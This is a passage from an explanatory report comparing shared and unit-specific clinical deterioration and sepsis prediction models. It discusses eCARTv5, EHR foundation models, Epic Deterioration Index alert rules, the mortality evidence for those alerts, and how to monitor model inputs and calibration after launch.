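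eCARTv5, the deterioration model from Churpek and colleagues, shows how well a model for a single setting can do. They trained it on 901,491 admissions in Illinois and left out patients who never stayed on a general ward. It predicts death on the ward or transfer to an ICU within 24 hours, an outcome that applies only to ward patients.

Building for one setting also let the developers account for differences in how often ward nurses measured patients. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and used one set of inputs per block, so that patients measured more often did not dominate the training data.

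In later tests at 21 hospitals in four other states, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834 in 1,769,461 past admissions and 0.828 in 205,946 admissions scored live, compared with 0.766 and 0.767 for NEWS. At the higher of two suggested thresholds, eCARTv5 identified 38.6% of the cases in the past data with a PPV of 14.2%, and the median warning time was five hours.

This is strong evidence that a ward model can transfer to wards elsewhere, but it doesn't cover ICUs or clinics. The scores also can't be read as risks, because the developers trained the model on data in which half the cases were positive, then converted its output to a scale from 0 to 100. Only 9% of scores of 93 or more were followed by a deterioration within 24 hours.

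The best argument for separate models is that several things change at once between settings. A ward model and an ICU model can predict different outcomes, use different look-back windows and treat a normal blood pressure differently. The main drawback is that each model needs enough data of its own. The 30-bed ward in the earlier example would have about 66 cases a year, far too few to train a model like eCARTv5, which has 97 inputs. A separate ward model is realistic for a large health system or a vendor, but rarely for a single ward.

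### The case for one shared model

A shared model can learn from every case in the hospital, which matters most when the outcome is rare. It can also estimate a patient's risk throughout a stay, from the emergency department to a ward and then to the ICU. With separate models, the predicted risk can jump at transfer just because the model has changed.

One way to build a shared model is to use only inputs that are similar in every setting. *Development of a machine learning–based sepsis prediction model for real-world clinical settings* (Hwang, You and colleagues, 2026) took this approach at Severance Hospital in Seoul. The researchers left out vital signs because staff measured them at different intervals in different settings, many values were missing, and the recorded times often didn't match those of the laboratory tests. Their model used laboratory results and basic information such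 as age and long-term illness. Its AUROC was 0.95 in 22,400 patients, and the researchers say that emergency departments, clinics and wards could use it without further customisation.

The study's design doesn't support that claim. The 7,655 patients with sepsis came from every department, but the 14,745 without it had all arrived at the emergency department with fever or a low temperature. The model could therefore score well partly by detecting who was already an inpatient. For example, blood oxygen was higher in the patients with sepsis, which the researchers attribute to oxygen treatment. They acknowledge the uneven selection as a limitation, but did not report accuracy by setting or test the model at another hospital.

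Even without vital signs, the remaining data differ between settings. Several of the most important inputs came from arterial blood gas tests, which clinics seldom perform and ward staff order selectively. The software replaced missing values with the median, so an untested patient would appear to have average results. The published sensitivity (92%), specificity (79%) and PPV (78%) imply that about 45% of the test records were positive for sepsis. If only 3% were positive, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 12%.

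By contrast, foundation models use almost everything in the record. Developers first train a model on whole patient records without choosing an outcome, usually by having it predict the next entry. They can then use the model to predict many different outcomes. *Context Clues* showed that these models can benefit from longer patient histories. Other work in 2025 also focused on longer inputs, larger models and more data.

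*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues, 2026) examined which patients foundation models learn from when trained on electronic health records. A common method joins all records end to end and draws training passages from them, so a patient with 10,000 entries contributes about 100 times as much as one with 100. In MIMIC-IV, half the patients had 338 entries or fewer, but most of the training material came from far longer records. Long records also contained more of the outcomes that the models would later predict. A shared model trained this way learns mostly from people who have had a lot of hospital care, even if they are a minority of the patients in the database.

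The researchers changed the sampling to give patients more equal weight. On four MIMIC-IV tasks, this raised the F1 score by 9.3% and the AUPRC by 2.7% in relative terms, with no new data and no change to the model's design. The method also helped in eICU and in a Korean database of surgical patients. But they trained a new model for each database, so the results don't show that a model trained on one database works on another.

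These models' risk estimates are also coarse, which is a problem on wards. The software generates 20 possible continuations of a patient's record and counts how many contain the outcome, so the smallest estimate above zero is normally 5%. A patient with a true risk of 3% would get an estimate of zero more than half the time. A ward would need many more continuations per patient to distinguish low risks from very low ones.

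### Comparing shared and separate models

Neither the eCARTv5 study nor the Korean one trained both shared and separate models on the same patients, so their AUROCs don't show which approach is more accurate. Researchers in Palma de Mallorca tested a shared sepsis model unit by unit but had no separate models to compare it with. The four-database study directly compared the two approaches, but only across ICUs. Models trained on all four databases, including the one used for testing, generally did as well as or better than models trained on a single database. This favours sharing data between similar units, but the result may not hold for wards and ICUs, which differ in more ways than ICUs differ from each other.

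A health system with enough data can compare the two approaches itself by training one shared model, with the type of unit as an input, and a separate model for each type of unit. It then tests both approaches on the same later patients and compares log loss, calibration and net benefit in each unit. Including the type of unit as an input allows the shared model's baseline risk to differ between units. In a tree-based model, it also allows the effect of blood pressure or lactate to differ. In a regression, the developers have to add interaction terms to allow this.

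The shared model is usually easier to maintain, which favors it when the two approaches perform equally well. If the separate model performs better only in the ICU, the hospital can use it there and keep the shared model elsewhere.

### Thresholds and alert rules in use

Unless a model's risks are calibrated in every unit, each unit needs its own threshold. Even hospitals using the same product on similar wards choose different thresholds. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, sends its highest-level alert when the Epic Deterioration Index reaches 60, while Stanford used 65, according to The Hospitalist.

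At RWJBarnabas, a committee first checked how often alerts fired and for whom at the group's main hospital, then adjusted them because they were too sensitive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The software now holds back alerts for patients already receiving intensive care or comfort care, and for those with a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). Duke's deterioration model recalculates risk every 20 minutes and mutes a patient's alerts for six hours after each one, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute.

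### Did automatic alerts reduce deaths?

The evaluation of the RWJBarnabas alerts by Nahass and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports these results:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences in risk. The unadjusted figures give a fall of 24%, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with.

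A before-and-after comparison can't establish that the alerts drove the reduction, although Pennic writes that the study proved it. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the health record. A co-author told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the hospitals had standardised their rapid response teams and kept a full team available around the clock. The researchers credit the combination of changes.

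The size of the effect also suggests that the extra calls were not the only cause. If they accounted for the entire adjusted fall in deaths, roughly one extra call in four would have saved a life, which is implausibly high. However, earlier calls may also have helped patients who would have had a call anyway.

The definition of "high-risk" could have made the benefit look larger than it was. Patients entered the study when their score reached a threshold. If nurses took more readings after their training, each patient would have had more chances to reach it, and the group could have included more patients who were less ill. Risk adjustment removes this effect only to the extent that the recorded data capture how ill patients were.

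Two other designs give stronger evidence of causation. The Stanford study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold on four medical units. The two groups should be nearly identical except that one triggers alerts. The group with alerts had fewer escalations of care, such as emergency calls and ICU transfers. This result applies to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest.

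NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use a warning system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The system analysed nurses' documentation, so the trial supports early warning in general but not the Epic index.

The Epic index is not especially accurate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, the index had an AUROC of 0.808, one of the lowest. Some of the researchers had developed eCART, one of the other scores compared. If the alerts in New Jersey did save lives, the speed and quality of the response probably mattered at least as much as the score.

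### Which patients gain from a complex model

A hospital may not need a complex model for every patient. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 2,080,765 encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. The researchers compared three ways of predicting death within 24 hours: NEWS, simplified versions of NEWS, and a tree-based model that added laboratory results and medical history.

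| Change in correct identifications per 10,000 patients, compared with NEWS | Complex model | Simplified NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | +78.1 | −60.2 |

Across all patients, the complex model added at most 1.9 correct identifications per 10,000. The contrast arises partly because few low-risk patients die within a day, so no model can identify many deaths among them. The study measured how well the scores identified deaths but not whether patients benefited, so the summary's title overstates the findings.

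Yesil suggests using simple scores for low-risk patients and reserving complex models for the rest. This could save nurses' time, but a model that starts only when NEWS reaches 7 can't warn staff before then. A hospital that wants earlier warnings would have to test whether the complex model identifies future high-risk patients sooner, using a prediction window longer than 24 hours.

### Monitoring inputs as well as accuracy

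After launch, the hospital should keep measuring calibration and AUROC in each unit, but changes in these take longer to detect when outcomes are rare. With 66 cases a year, the 30-bed ward would need a year of data to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 25%. A change in the inputs can show up within days. If 10% of patients normally lack a lactate result and a new laboratory code doubles that share, the number of patient-days without a result would rise from about 21 to 42 in the first week.

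| Measure in each unit | A problem it can reveal | Time needed on one ward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients without each input | A changed laboratory code or testing policy | Days |
| Readings per patient per day, and age of the latest | A new nursing schedule or wearable monitor | Days |
| Alerts per day | A threshold that no longer suits the patients | Days to weeks |
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | Risks that have become too high or too low | A year or more |
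| AUROC and calibration slope | Inputs that now relate differently to the outcome | Often several years, so pool similar wards |

A hospital that monitors only a model's AUROC can miss other important changes when the model goes live, as the published eCARTv5 results show. Between the past data and the live test, the average number of scores per admission rose from 78 to 158 in one health system, from 64 to 88 in another and from 81 to 105 in the third, where gaps in breathing-rate trends also became more common. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.01 in any of them. Nurses may have measured patients more often, or the live software may have received each round of readings in several parts and recalculated the score each time. Either way, patients had more chances to cross the alert threshold.

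Successful alerts complicate both monitoring and retraining. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with alerts would deteriorate without help, and staff prevent deterioration in eight of them. The measured PPV falls from 20% to 12%, even though the alerts worked as intended. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, it will assign similar patients a lower risk and may stop flagging them.

To limit this, the hospital should store every alert and what staff did about it, and keep the results of the silent run as a record of the model's accuracy before anyone acted on its scores. It can also compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, as the Stanford researchers did. If the patients just above it do better, a fall in PPV may mean that the alerts are working, and lowering everyone's predicted risk would be a mistake.
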